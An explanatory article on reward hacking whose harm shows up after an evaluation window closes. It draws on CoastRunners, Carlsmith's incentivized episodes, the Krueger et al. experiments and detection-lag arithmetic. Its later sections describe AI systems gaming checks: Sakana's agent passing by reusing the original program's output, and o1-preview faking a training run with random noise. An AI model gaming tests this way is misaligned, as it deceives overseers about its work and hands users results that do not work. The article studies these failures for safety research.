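# Reward exploits whose harm appears after the evaluation ends

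## Rewards, episodes and why game-playing exploits were caught quickly

A reward exploit is behaviour that raises a score while failing, or damaging, whatever people meant the score to represent. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and their best-known example comes from a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. A ranking algorithm or a trader can also score well on a measure while badly serving the people who set it. Some exploits do harm that appears only after scoring has finished, or in a place where the people keeping score do not look. How long such harm goes unnoticed depends a good deal on the setting, and simple games are about the easiest setting in which to notice it.

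### Rewards and proxies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. When it acts, it receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that the actions that led to higher total reward become more likely. Here, "reward" also covers any other score that people train, rank or pay a system to raise, such as a trader's bonus.

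Designers often want something a computer cannot measure. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives two reasons. The goal may be reached so rarely that an agent gets no useful signal from it, or it may be hard to define exactly, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation. Designers therefore pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as passed tests for working software or watch time for enjoyment.

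*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines one way a proxy can go wrong. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. For any policy *a*, let P(*a*) be its expected total on the proxy and T(*a*) its expected total on the true reward, which captures what the designers want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies *a* and *b* such that P(*a*) < P(*b*) and T(*a*) > T(*b*), so that moving from *a* to *b* raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward.

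Skalse and colleagues mainly found that hackability is very hard to rule out. If the agent may adopt any policy, including ones that choose partly at random, then every proxy is hackable except in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant and so rates all policies alike. Nontrivial unhackable proxies do exist if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. The researchers rightly call their definition conservative, since the existence of a bad pair of policies does not mean that training will ever move an agent from one to the other. Still, because designers cannot count on a flawless proxy, they have to rely on noticing when a system has found a flaw.

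That may happen abruptly. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments by other groups in which the proxy and the true reward rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### Episodes and the evaluation window

An episode is one unit of activity that ends in a reward, such as a game, a coding task or a conversation. OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), example code for training agents on web games, shows how plain the idea is in practice. An episode ends when the game is over or when the agent has used up its allotted number of steps. The program then prints the sum of the rewards and the length of the run, sets both counters to zero and starts again. Nothing passes from one game to the next except what the agent has learned. (Theorists draw the boundary more exactly, by asking which rewards training uses to adjust which actions.)

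The evaluation window is the set of effects that can change the reward, and it is limited in both time and scope. If a racing game gives points only for hitting targets, the window covers one run and, within that run, only the targets. An off-episode consequence is an effect outside the window, either because it comes later or because it falls on someone or something that isn't scored.

Read strictly, that includes a mid-race crash that loses no points. But such a crash is easy to deal with because anyone watching can see it. Every reward exploit involves something the score leaves out, so being unscored is not enough to hide a harm. A harm stays hidden when nobody able to act can observe it. The detection lag is the time from the first use of an exploit to when someone able to act recognises it.

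### The boat that went in circles

In December 2016 OpenAI released *Universe*, a software platform on which an agent uses a computer much as a person does, by looking at the pixels on a screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI trained agents on several games, including a boat race called CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the CoastRunners outcome in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

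Most people who play CoastRunners think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track the informal goal, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems play racing games.

The trained agent did not finish the race. It found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20 percent more than human players on average. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei added that the targets gave the boat a burst of speed, so it looped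 faster and faster. He thought the behaviour was in one sense unsurprising, because circling earned the most points.

Google DeepMind (2020) explained the incident through reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way to a goal so that it learns sooner. Shaping can change which strategy is best, and here the rewards for hitting targets made circling better than racing.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses a simplified version of the race, played on a five-by-five board with a track that runs around a wall and four tiles marked with arrows. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can step onto one arrow tile from the correct side, step off and repeat, gaining a net 1 point every two steps. An agent that does only this for the full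 200 steps of an episode scores about 100. Its true return, which the program records separately and does not show to the agent, stays at zero. An agent trained only on the proxy finds this trick without help.

Amodei doubted that one can predict an agent's behaviour from its reward, since small changes in the reward can produce large changes in behaviour. Dharna and colleagues point out that the reward rule was only part of the cause. If the targets had stood in slightly different places, or if the course had had no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle. To foresee the circling, even a careful designer would have had to study the rule and the whole map together, and it was far easier to let the agent play and watch.

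### Why people noticed

OpenAI did not publish the date when someone first saw the boat circling. It had only recently begun using Universe when Clark and Amodei wrote their account, which came out sixteen days after the platform's public release. The exploit therefore probably went unnoticed for weeks at most, and the set-up suggests a much shorter time. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk that opens with the boat race, Laidlaw (2025) said of reward hacking that "you kind of know it when you see it". That was true of the boat because four conditions held.

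A CoastRunners race is a few laps long, so an episode lasted minutes. One person could watch a whole run, then watch another if they doubted what they had seen.

The fires, the collisions and the missed finish all happened within the episode, between the start of a run and its end, so nobody had to track the boat afterwards to discover the failure. Attribution, which means showing that the system, and not something else, caused a harm, also took no work, because one agent was steering one boat.

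The intended outcome was visible on the same screen. The agent worked from the pixels of an ordinary display, so a person could watch the same display, and OpenAI's instructions for the starter code explain how to open a viewer. The watcher could see that the boat was not following the course, and needed no expertise to recognize the problem, because practically everyone knows what a boat race is for.

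This condition mattered more than it may seem, because the score by itself gave no warning. An agent that beats human players by 20 percent looks like a success in a table of benchmark results, and a researcher who read only the table would have had no reason to open the viewer. The grid version has a second number, the true return, that exposes the exploit automatically. CoastRunners had no such number, so a person had to judge the agent's behavior by their own idea of what racing means.

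Finally, a researcher could test a changed reward on the same day. This is an inference from the equipment, since OpenAI reported no repair. The game's points were fixed by its makers' programming, as Amodei said, but the researchers could still have changed what the agent learned from. Clark and Amodei suggested having it imitate human players, who would nearly all try to complete the course, or having people rate its episodes. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough.

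The starter code's documentation gives training times for Neon Race, another web racing game on the same platform. With sixteen copies of the agent playing in parallel, training reached 80 percent of the maximum score in one to two hours and the full score in about twelve. OpenAI did not promise the same performance on other games, but only the order of magnitude matters here. Someone who changed the reward in the morning could expect to see by evening whether the boat still circled and whether the new reward had a flaw of its own.

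The mistake also did little harm. Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, and even a researcher who took a month to notice it would have lost little besides computing time.

These conditions are properties of the task and the people around it, not of the learning algorithm. A far more capable agent that circled in the same lagoon would be just as easy to catch. A crude agent might keep exploiting its reward for a year if nobody could see the results until then.

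### Taking the conditions away

The boat race exploit would have been harder to catch under different conditions. If a race lasted a year, nobody would watch all of it, and a researcher who suspected the reward was flawed would have to wait another year to learn whether a new one was better. If the race were short but the collisions weakened the other boats' hulls so that they sank the following season, every run would look fine. When a boat did sink, its owner would have to work out whether the cause was last season's collisions, bad maintenance or the weather. If the watchers saw only the points and not the boats, they would judge the circling agent a success.

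Real tasks tend to lack several of the conditions that allowed game-playing exploits to be caught quickly. Amodei described two contributing factors to Wiblin. A reward usually refers to a few things in a large environment, so an agent has many ways to damage the thousands of things its designers care about but never wrote down. People also do not have time to check every action a system takes, so much of its behaviour goes unseen, even when it would look wrong to anyone who saw it. Skalse and colleagues name algorithmic trading and content recommendation among the settings where unintended results of optimising a proxy can be catastrophic. In both settings, an observer cannot see the outcome by watching one short run.

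What happens to detection when any of the four conditions is missing? After the harm is noticed, somebody must still trace it to its source, change the reward and check the change, and each step can be slow for its own reasons.

Harm can fall outside the episode in five main ways. It can accumulate, as when an AI system writes code that passes its tests but makes the program a little harder to change each time. It can be spread thin, as when a feed ranked by clicks affects each of millions of people too slightly for any of them to notice. It can be rare and large, as when a trader shows steady profits for years on a position that carries a small chance of ruin. It can depend on a user's later choices, as when someone rates advice immediately and acts on it weeks later. Finally, it can affect third parties, as when an AI agent doing a task for one person damages something that belongs to another.

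Harm can take a long time to detect even if it happened quickly. In some cases the damage had already occurred and somebody concealed it, or nobody had the job of looking for it. An inspection would have found that damage sooner, but it cannot find damage that has yet to occur.

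## What falls outside an episode, and what training does about it

Designers choose where an episode ends, but the training algorithm determines which consequences of an action can change the agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

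The intuitive episode is a unit that designers pick because it seems natural, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is harder to identify. For an agent acting at a given moment, it is the period afterwards over which training penalises the agent for not optimising. Events after that period have no causal influence on the updates that the training algorithm makes to the agent.

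Training directly pushes an agent only towards results within the incentivized episode, but the agent may still come to pursue results beyond it. Suppose designers train an agent to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The updates depend on how many coins it has after ten minutes, so a coin it could pick up in the eleventh minute does not affect them. The agent might still end up with the goal of collecting coins over all time, because an agent with that goal could do just as well in the first ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected for effects a trillion years away, although some people do plan that far ahead.

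The incentivized episode also cannot be longer than the training run. If training starts on 1 January and finishes on 1 July, no update can depend on something that took more than six months to happen. A fault that takes eight months to appear therefore cannot affect training unless someone predicts it. Carlsmith leaves predictions out of his definition. If a supervisor forecasts the results of an action and rewards the action immediately, the update depends on the forecast, not on the results.

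In many games the two kinds of episode probably coincide, because nothing carries over when the board resets. Carlsmith gives several cases where they may not. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it would be natural to call each prediction an episode. But as he understands the usual design, training also pushes the model to do some of the work needed to predict later tokens. Designers can also lengthen the incentivized episode by accident. If they edit the rewards for finished episodes, an agent may gain from protecting its recorded score long after the task is over.

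Researchers sometimes cross the episode boundary on purpose. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), a language-model agent attempts the same task several times. Each attempt is an episode, and the environment resets after it, but the agent keeps the full transcript of its earlier attempts and the researchers assess it on the whole series. The agent can therefore do well by using its first attempt to explore, even if that attempt scores badly.

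Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as a length of time, whereas an evaluation window also has a scope. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested a related idea that covers both time and scope, which is to include everything on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. If a factory pollutes a river, the people who fish downstream are not on such a path unless they sue within the month and the fine reduces the factory manager's bonus.

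### Three parts of true value

The effects of a policy can be divided according to where they fall. Write T(*a*) for the true value of policy *a*, as in the definition of hackability, and split it into three parts:

T(*a*) = W(*a*) + L(*a*) + U(*a*)

W is the value that arises within the evaluation window. L is the value that arises later for the people whose interests the reward was supposed to represent. U is the value to everyone the reward leaves out, whenever it arises.

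Suppose a factory owner pays a manager according to each month's profit, and this proxy measures W perfectly, so that P(*a*) = W(*a*). Proper maintenance costs 2 a month, and skipping it leads to repairs that cost 5 the following year. Disposing of waste safely costs 3, while dumping it in the river does 6 worth of damage to people downstream.

| Manager's policy | Reward (W) | Later value (L) | Value to unscored parties (U) | True value (T) |
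|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain machines, dispose of waste safely | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Skip maintenance | 12 | −5 | 0 | 7 |
| Dump waste | 13 | 0 | −6 | 7 |
| Skip maintenance and dump waste | 15 | −5 | −6 | 4 |

The manager's reward rises from 10 to 15 while the true value falls from 10 to 4. By skipping maintenance, the manager avoids a cost of 2 during the month but incurs a cost of 5 afterward. This reward is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, even though it contains no measurement error. In the boat race, by contrast, the points were a bad measure of racing even within a single race.

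The reward excludes unscored benefits as well as unscored harms. A manager who trains an apprentice pays for the training this month and gets no credit for the apprentice's work next year.

The damage in this example is limited because there are only two corners to cut. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a more general model in which the reward depends on only some of the attributes of the world that people value. They worked out the conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low. Their result concerns what can happen in the limit and does not predict how far a real system will go before its designers stop it.

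### What training does with unscored effects

Now suppose a program that learns by trial and error replaces the manager. It disposes of waste safely and skips maintenance in a given month with probability *p*. Its expected reward is 10(1 − *p*) + 12*p*, or 10 + 2*p*, and its expected true value is 10 − 3*p*. Training increases *p* because a higher *p* raises the expected reward.

The expression for expected reward does not include the repair bill of 5. Every update would be the same if the bill were 5,000, or if skipping maintenance somehow saved the factory 5 next year. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on the program to cause or avoid breakdowns. The breakdowns are a by-product of a policy that scores well because it saves 2 a month.

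Training would leave the program's attitude to breakdowns unchanged only if avoiding them were free. Suppose the program first learned by imitating careful human managers, and so began with a habit of maintaining the machines. Maintenance costs 2 a month, so training will wear the habit away. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an AI system that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. If it instead writes a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it will lose reward, and training will push against the goal that led it to write the letter. Training would push against concern for next year's machines for the same reason, whenever that concern lowers this month's score.

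Training can still affect what happens after an episode indirectly. A program that learns to check its work because checking raises its score may also cause fewer faults later. Carlsmith considers a company that wants an AI system to maximise long-term profit and immediately rewards it for actions that look likely to do so. The best-scoring policy might be to actually pursue long-term profit if the company judges those actions well enough, but if it judges badly, the system may learn to produce plans that merely impress the judges. In either case, the effect on later value depends on how closely that value correlates with what scores well now, which designers cannot work out from the length of the episode.

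### An agent that plays against its own past

All this assumes that designers know where the incentivized episode ends. Carlsmith gives an example in which they might get it wrong. Each day an agent can either take +1 reward for itself (defect) or give +10 to the next day's agent (cooperate), and the designers call each day an episode. Over ten days, an agent that always defects collects 10 in total, while one that always cooperates collects 90, since every day's agent but the first receives 10.

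If a day is the incentivized episode, training will still produce defection. Defecting brings 1 more than cooperating whether the day begins with a gift (11 versus 10) or not (1 versus 0), and the update gives no credit to the earlier choice that produced the gift. Carlsmith took this argument from conversations with reinforcement learning researchers and was unsure that it always holds. Some algorithms make larger updates when the reward is higher than expected. A day that begins with a gift is better than expected whatever the agent does next, so training might reinforce cooperation, at least at first.

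Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, had already run an experiment of this kind with different payoffs. Their agent played repeated rounds, and its reward in each depended on its current and previous choices.

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −1/2 |

Cooperating costs the agent 1/2 in the current round and brings it 1 in the next. A steady cooperator averages 0 per round and a steady defector averages −1/2. The researchers set each agent's learning algorithm to count only the current round's reward, so training that stayed within that limit would produce defection. Cooperation would mean that training had taken later rounds into account. Cooperation in this sense can be undesirable, because a recommendation algorithm that does the equivalent might accept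 worse predictions today to make its users easier to predict tomorrow.

The researchers first tested REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward it brings. It almost always learned to defect, as they intended.

They then added population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of agents from the best-scoring fifth. The payoffs did not change, and each agent still learned only from its current round. But when the population was large and the intervals were short, the agents often learned to cooperate. Part of the reason is that a steady cooperator's latest score is 0 and a steady defector's is −1/2, so the method copies the cooperator.

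Krueger and colleagues tested whether this was specific to population-based training by replacing it with a second layer of REINFORCE that optimised the total reward over the last few rounds. The second layer also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

They also found that cooperation could appear without any added layer. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, estimates the average reward for each action and, in this experiment, usually chose the action with the higher estimate. If the agent had been equally likely to cooperate or defect in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, which pays 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which pays −1/2, so its two estimates can be nearly equal. In 10 of 30 runs the agent ended up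 cooperating most of the time, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 rounds. For these runs, the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of having defected for −1/2 and set up its first round as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

In all these comparisons the payoffs and the length of a round were the same, and only the learning procedure differed. A designer could not have told from the reward rule alone whether the agent would act for the sake of later rounds. Carlsmith thinks that studying the training process closely should in theory reveal many, perhaps all, of the incentives at work, but he also thinks experiments are important. The Q-learning result supports him on experiments, because few people would guess from the description of an algorithm that ignores future reward that it could learn to invest in the future.

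A suitable experiment gives the agent an action that lowers its reward in one specified episode and raises it in the next, then checks whether the trained agent takes it. An agent may not take the action because training does not encourage it, or because the agent lacks the capacity or experience to discover it, so Krueger and colleagues kept their tests extremely simple. But each of their REINFORCE agents consisted of a single adjustable number, so we cannot infer from the results how often large systems learn across episodes. Developers also select among systems when they train several versions and keep the best, but Carlsmith expects this looser selection to push much more weakly than the main training algorithm.

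Krueger and colleagues also tested a more realistic setting, a simulated news service in which a program was judged by how accurately it predicted the kind of article each user would click. They assumed that showing people an article makes them more interested in its topic, and that people come back more often if they like what the service shows them. The program could therefore raise its accuracy by predicting better, or by changing who used the service and what they liked. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among programs that were more than 60 percent accurate. The researchers describe the simulation as an extremely crude picture of reality. They built the changes in users into it, and found that a different training method with the same measure of success could speed those changes up.

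One remedy tested, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that the next agent to arrive benefits from any cooperation. In the payoff game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, but with ten agents and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the news simulation, it had no significant effect on how quickly or how much the users changed.

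If training reached past the end of an episode, the agent would take account of later effects, but only those that change its own later reward. If the factory program's updates also depended on next year's profit, the program would have a reason to maintain the machines. It would also have a reason to lock customers into contracts they later regret, and it would still have no reason to keep waste out of the river.

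### Side effects and exploits

One could object that much of this is not reward exploitation, because an agent that damages something nobody scored has not cheated. AI researchers already call such damage a side effect. *Parenting* (2019), a paper on training agents with human guidance, treats the two separately. In its example of reward hacking, an agent has to water a garden and earns reward for each plant that looks green, but it can step into a bucket of water that makes the whole garden appear watered. In its example of a side effect, an agent has to reach a goal quickly, and the fastest route involves pushing a box out of the way into a corner, where nobody can get it out.

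The distinction between exploits and side effects is worth keeping, but it should depend on what the reward encourages, not on what gets damaged. A useful test is whether avoiding the harm would have reduced the agent's reward. Let *a* be the policy that does the harm, and let *b* be the best-scoring policy the agent could have learned that does not. If *b* scores lower than *a*, the agent gained by doing harm, and the behaviour is an exploit. If they score the same, the harm is a side effect.

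Skipping maintenance is an exploit because the manager who skips it scores 12 and the one who does it scores 10. If the manager instead runs a noisy machine at night when running it by day would produce the same profit, the neighbours lose sleep and the manager gains nothing, so the noise is a side effect. By this test, the box in the corner is an exploit, despite its label in *Parenting*, because the agent's reward depends on speed and going around the box takes longer.

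This fits the definition of reward hacking in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which requires an agent to gain reward from the flaw. A monthly profit figure that leaves out the neighbours' sleep is flawed, but a manager who runs the machine at night gains nothing from the omission.

The test can be hard to apply, because policy *b* is hypothetical. OpenAI's boat caught fire repeatedly as it circled, and OpenAI did not report whether it could have earned the same points without catching fire. If it could, the fires were a side effect of an exploit. Designers can sometimes find out by training a second agent with a heavy penalty for the harm and comparing the two agents on the original reward. The answer may also change over time, because a more skilled agent may find a way to earn reward from damage that brought a clumsy one none.

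The difference in scores shows how large a penalty is needed to stop the behaviour. A tiny penalty on noise would be enough to make the manager run the machine by day, since the two schedules are otherwise equally profitable. A penalty for skipping maintenance has to be greater than 2 to outweigh the gain from skipping it. Without any penalty, training neither encourages nor discourages side effects. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, so it may still occur incidentally.

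Researchers have looked for general penalties so that designers do not have to list every kind of damage. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), designers usually adjust the reward by hand each time something goes wrong, which does not address effects they neither foresaw nor observed. The paper proposes an automatically calculated additional reward for leaving the agent able to do other tasks later. However, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) showed in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that existing approaches to penalizing side effects could give an agent a reason to prevent any irreversible change to its environment, including changes made by other agents.

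Exploits are also harder to notice, because the harm comes with a better score. Monthly profit is the same whether a manager runs a noisy machine by day or by night, so an owner who compares two managers by profit learns nothing about the noise. But a manager who skips maintenance earns 12 while a careful one earns 10, so the owner may well promote the wrong person.

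## The steps between an exploit and its repair, and how delay lengthens each

The factory owner who promotes the wrong manager will eventually find out, because machines that nobody maintains break down. The owner can be sure the problem is fixed only after five steps: the manager uses the exploit, the harm appears, someone observes it, someone attributes it to the exploit, and someone makes a repair and confirms that it works.

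### Counting the months

Suppose each month of skipped maintenance causes a breakdown twelve months later, and the owner reads the accounts at the end of every month.

| Event | Months taken | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| The manager starts skipping maintenance | 0 | 0 |
| Machines start to break down | 12 | 12 |
| The owner sees repair bills in the accounts | 1 | 13 |
| The owner rules out faulty parts and finds the maintenance log blank | 2 | 15 |
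| The owner ties the manager's bonus to maintenance | 1 | 16 |
| The accounts show that the breakdowns have stopped | 13 | 29 |

The detection lag lasts 15 months and ends when the owner finds the blank log. The harm takes 12 months to appear, and the people involved cause the other three months of delay.

The wait after the repair is just as long. Each month's breakdowns come from maintenance the manager skipped a year earlier, so the machines keep breaking for a year after the bonus changes. During that year, the accounts look the same whether the new bonus has worked or failed.

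If D is the harm's delay, O the time it takes to observe the harm, A the time to attribute it and R the time to make the repair, then the detection lag is D + O + A. The time to a confirmed repair is 2D + 2O + A + R, which here gives 24 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 29 months. D and O count twice because confirming the repair requires waiting out the delay and observing again, but A counts once because the owner now knows what to look for. If everyone in the factory worked twice as fast, the total would fall only to 26½ months. If the first repair fails, the next one adds another R + D + O, or 14 months.

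The owner could shorten the second wait by watching whether the manager services the machines, instead of waiting to see whether they break. This works well once the owner knows that skipped maintenance caused the breakdowns. It works less well if the manager learns to service the machines only when the owner is there, and it doesn't help if nobody knows what caused the harm.

Some lags include almost no delay before the fault can be detected. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes Sakana AI's agent for speeding up programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana's test ran the original program, then the agent's version, and accepted the new version if the two outputs matched. In one case, the original program left its answer in the computer's memory, and the agent's version passed by leaving that answer in place and computing nothing. Sakana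 did not notice, and independent researchers found the exploit after the company had released the agent and its programs. The exploit was detectable from the first day, so the lag came entirely from who looked and how carefully.

When the harm is immediate and someone is counting it, all the steps can be short. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Returning to the previous version also made the repair easier to confirm, since OpenAI already had a record of how that version behaved in use. A rollback is less reassuring when the harm takes two years to appear and the previous version was in use for only six months.

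### Exposure and attempts

Exposure is the number of times an exploit is used before anyone recognises it, which equals the rate of use multiplied by the detection lag. The manager's exposure is 15 skipped months. For a popular AI system the rate is much higher. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 900 million weekly users in April 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw affects one in a thousand of them once a week, or 900,000 uses a week. A one-hour lag then means about 5,400 uses, and a two-year lag means about 94 million.

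This assumes a constant rate. If use doubles every year, a two-year lag covers three times as many uses as a one-year lag, because the second year has twice as many as the first.

The damage visible at detection is also only part of the total. When the owner recognises the exploit after 15 months, the bills for the first three skipped months have arrived, at 5 each. The other twelve are still to come, and changing the manager's bonus will not cancel them. The owner has seen 15 of an eventual 75, so judging the problem by the bills so far underestimates it by a factor of five.

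Delay also limits how many repairs people can try. If trying a repair and seeing the result takes one hour, a team working around the clock, or an automated program, can make 168 attempts in a week. If it takes two years, they can make five attempts in ten years. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-five chance of working. The chance that all five fail is about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), while the chance that all 168 fail is practically zero.

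The owner of five factories could try five repairs at once and have the results in two years. The chance that all five fail would be the same, but the owner couldn't use the failure of one repair to improve another. With a one-hour loop, the hundredth attempt can draw on the previous 99 failures.

### Models that leave before the harm arrives

The factory at least still has the same manager after 15 months. Companies that provide AI systems often replace them faster than that.

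OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. It retired the model from ChatGPT 174 days later, on 14 October, according to the company's notice as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), and OpenAI's guide *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* no longer lists it. If some habit of GPT-5.5 harms people a year after they use it, the first cases will appear in April 2027, six months after the model left ChatGPT. Testing before release cannot detect harm that takes this long to appear. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave OpenAI feedback on real uses before the release, but they could report only what had happened by then.

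Users dealt with one unchanging system for less than even those 174 days. In May, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant, the version for quick everyday answers. Before the October retirement, OpenAI also began using a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for people who chose GPT-5.5 with a longer thinking time. One user, ShaggyBeats, complained of having had no warning in the OpenAI forum thread *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?* If a researcher later asked such users which model had advised them, they might well give the wrong name.

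GPT-5.5 was not unusual. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that people who signed in to its coding tool Codex through ChatGPT would lose the model on 31 August, and asked them to move their scheduled tasks to a replacement before then.

Models last longer on the API, the service through which other companies' software uses them. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives October 2026 as the shutdown date for a version of GPT-4 that was more than three years old by then. GPT-5.5 also remains on the API, so researchers can still test it for a suspected flaw. But they cannot use it to find out how its former users would have fared with a different model.

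Replacing a model can at least end an exploit that nobody has noticed. If GPT-5.5 has a flaw that its successors lack, exposure ends after 174 days of use, however long detection takes. But if the successors share the flaw, exposure continues, and people looking for the cause have several models to examine.

Replacing a model for everyone at once also removes the comparison group that researchers need to find out whether the model caused a harm. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, conversations that users had begun on it continued automatically on newer models. The best guide to what would have happened without a model is a similar group of people who did not use it. If everyone moves at once, researchers can only compare people before and after the change, and much else changes in a year, including the model.

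Companies can preserve the comparison with a holdout, a group they keep on the old system for a long time. For ChatGPT, a 1 percent holdout would keep about nine million people on a model the company thinks is worse until the harm appeared. Everyone else would use several newer models in the meantime, so the comparison would measure their combined effect.

Ordinary releases create some unplanned comparison groups, but these are poor substitutes for planned ones. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.5 only to paying customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reported that the company also kept an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, available for three months for people who preferred it. People who pay for a chatbot or keep using an old version probably differ from other users in ways that matter, and three months is too short to reveal a harm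 that takes a year to appear.

The exploit may also affect the data that developers use to train the next model. Suppose a chatbot learns that flattering answers get good ratings. If its developers train the next model on those ratings, they will teach it to flatter too. If an AI system writes code that passes its tests but is hard to change, and other people publish that code, a later system may learn from it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback", which shows that user feedback can shape a later model, but not that an exploit has been passed on this way. In the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built, the program changed the users themselves, so even an accurate record of their clicks would have partly reflected the program's influence.

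An exploit that a new model inherits from an old one is harder to attribute. A researcher who compares the two models will find the same flaw in both, and may conclude that neither is the source. The repair also takes more work, because the developers have to clean the data as well as change the reward.

### Whether quick detection will last

People caught the CoastRunners boat circling in a lagoon because they could see what it was doing. It is unclear whether they will be able to do the same with more capable systems.

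In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), argued that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than unmeasurable ones. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that AI systems pursue measurable goals far beyond the point where those goals match what people want.

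In the comments, Christiano described how detection could fail. Developers might train AI systems to act in ways that are predicted to produce videos people will rate as acceptable. He thought this would probably prevent the systems from killing anyone, but that when things had gone badly wrong the videos would "still look fine". To see the problem, raters would have to understand facts too complicated for any human, so they couldn't judge the outcome by looking at the screen, as the person watching the boat race could.

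*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises the objection that people usually notice quickly when a new tool solves the wrong problem. Its example is George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s as a method for finding the best solution to problems with many constraints. He used it to plan his own diet, and it prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself.

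This is a good example of a fast loop, but Dantzig could see the mistake by reading the menu before he ate anything. One reply to the critique similarly argues that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people were free to ignore, while a system that acts on its own can do unexpected things before anyone realises. Dantzig would also have had more trouble spotting the problem with a diet that looked normal but slowly damaged his kidneys.

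Another argument in the critique is that Christiano's kind of failure should appear gradually, yet there was no particular sign of it by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use. Some people replied that social media feeds were a sign. Even if they weren't, the absence of signs would be weak evidence against this kind of failure. If a harm takes ten years to appear, both Christiano and his critics should expect to see nothing after five.

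The post that describes Sakana's agent is more hopeful, arguing that reward hacking should have better feedback loops than many other alignment problems because it already occurs in real systems. Researchers can collect and learn from many real cases, try a remedy and see whether the cases stop. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found attempts at reward hacking in between 1 and 2 percent of the tasks it gave to OpenAI's o3 model in two sets of tests. In another METR experiment, researchers asked the model o1-preview to speed up a script that trains a copy of an existing model further. After several failures, it changed the script to copy the existing model and add random noise, so that training appeared to have taken place. Anyone who reads the script can see the trick. Companies also have a commercial reason to stop such behaviour, because it makes their models less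 useful.

These cases show that people can catch exploits in short tasks whose results they can inspect, but they are poor evidence of how many exploits people miss. The post acknowledges that most public examples come from programming. It suggests that developers may train models harder on programming, or that models may be exploiting rewards in other fields without anyone talking about it. An exploit joins the list only when someone finds it, so the list favours exploits with short lags. Recent exploits will look especially easy to catch, because one that began in January and was found by October cannot have had a lag of more than ten months.

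One reader who agreed that the problem is worth studying noted that people can still spot most of these hacks "with enough effort", because models are not yet far better than people at writing code. The reader contrasted this with the future models that worry researchers most, which implies that the good feedback may be temporary.

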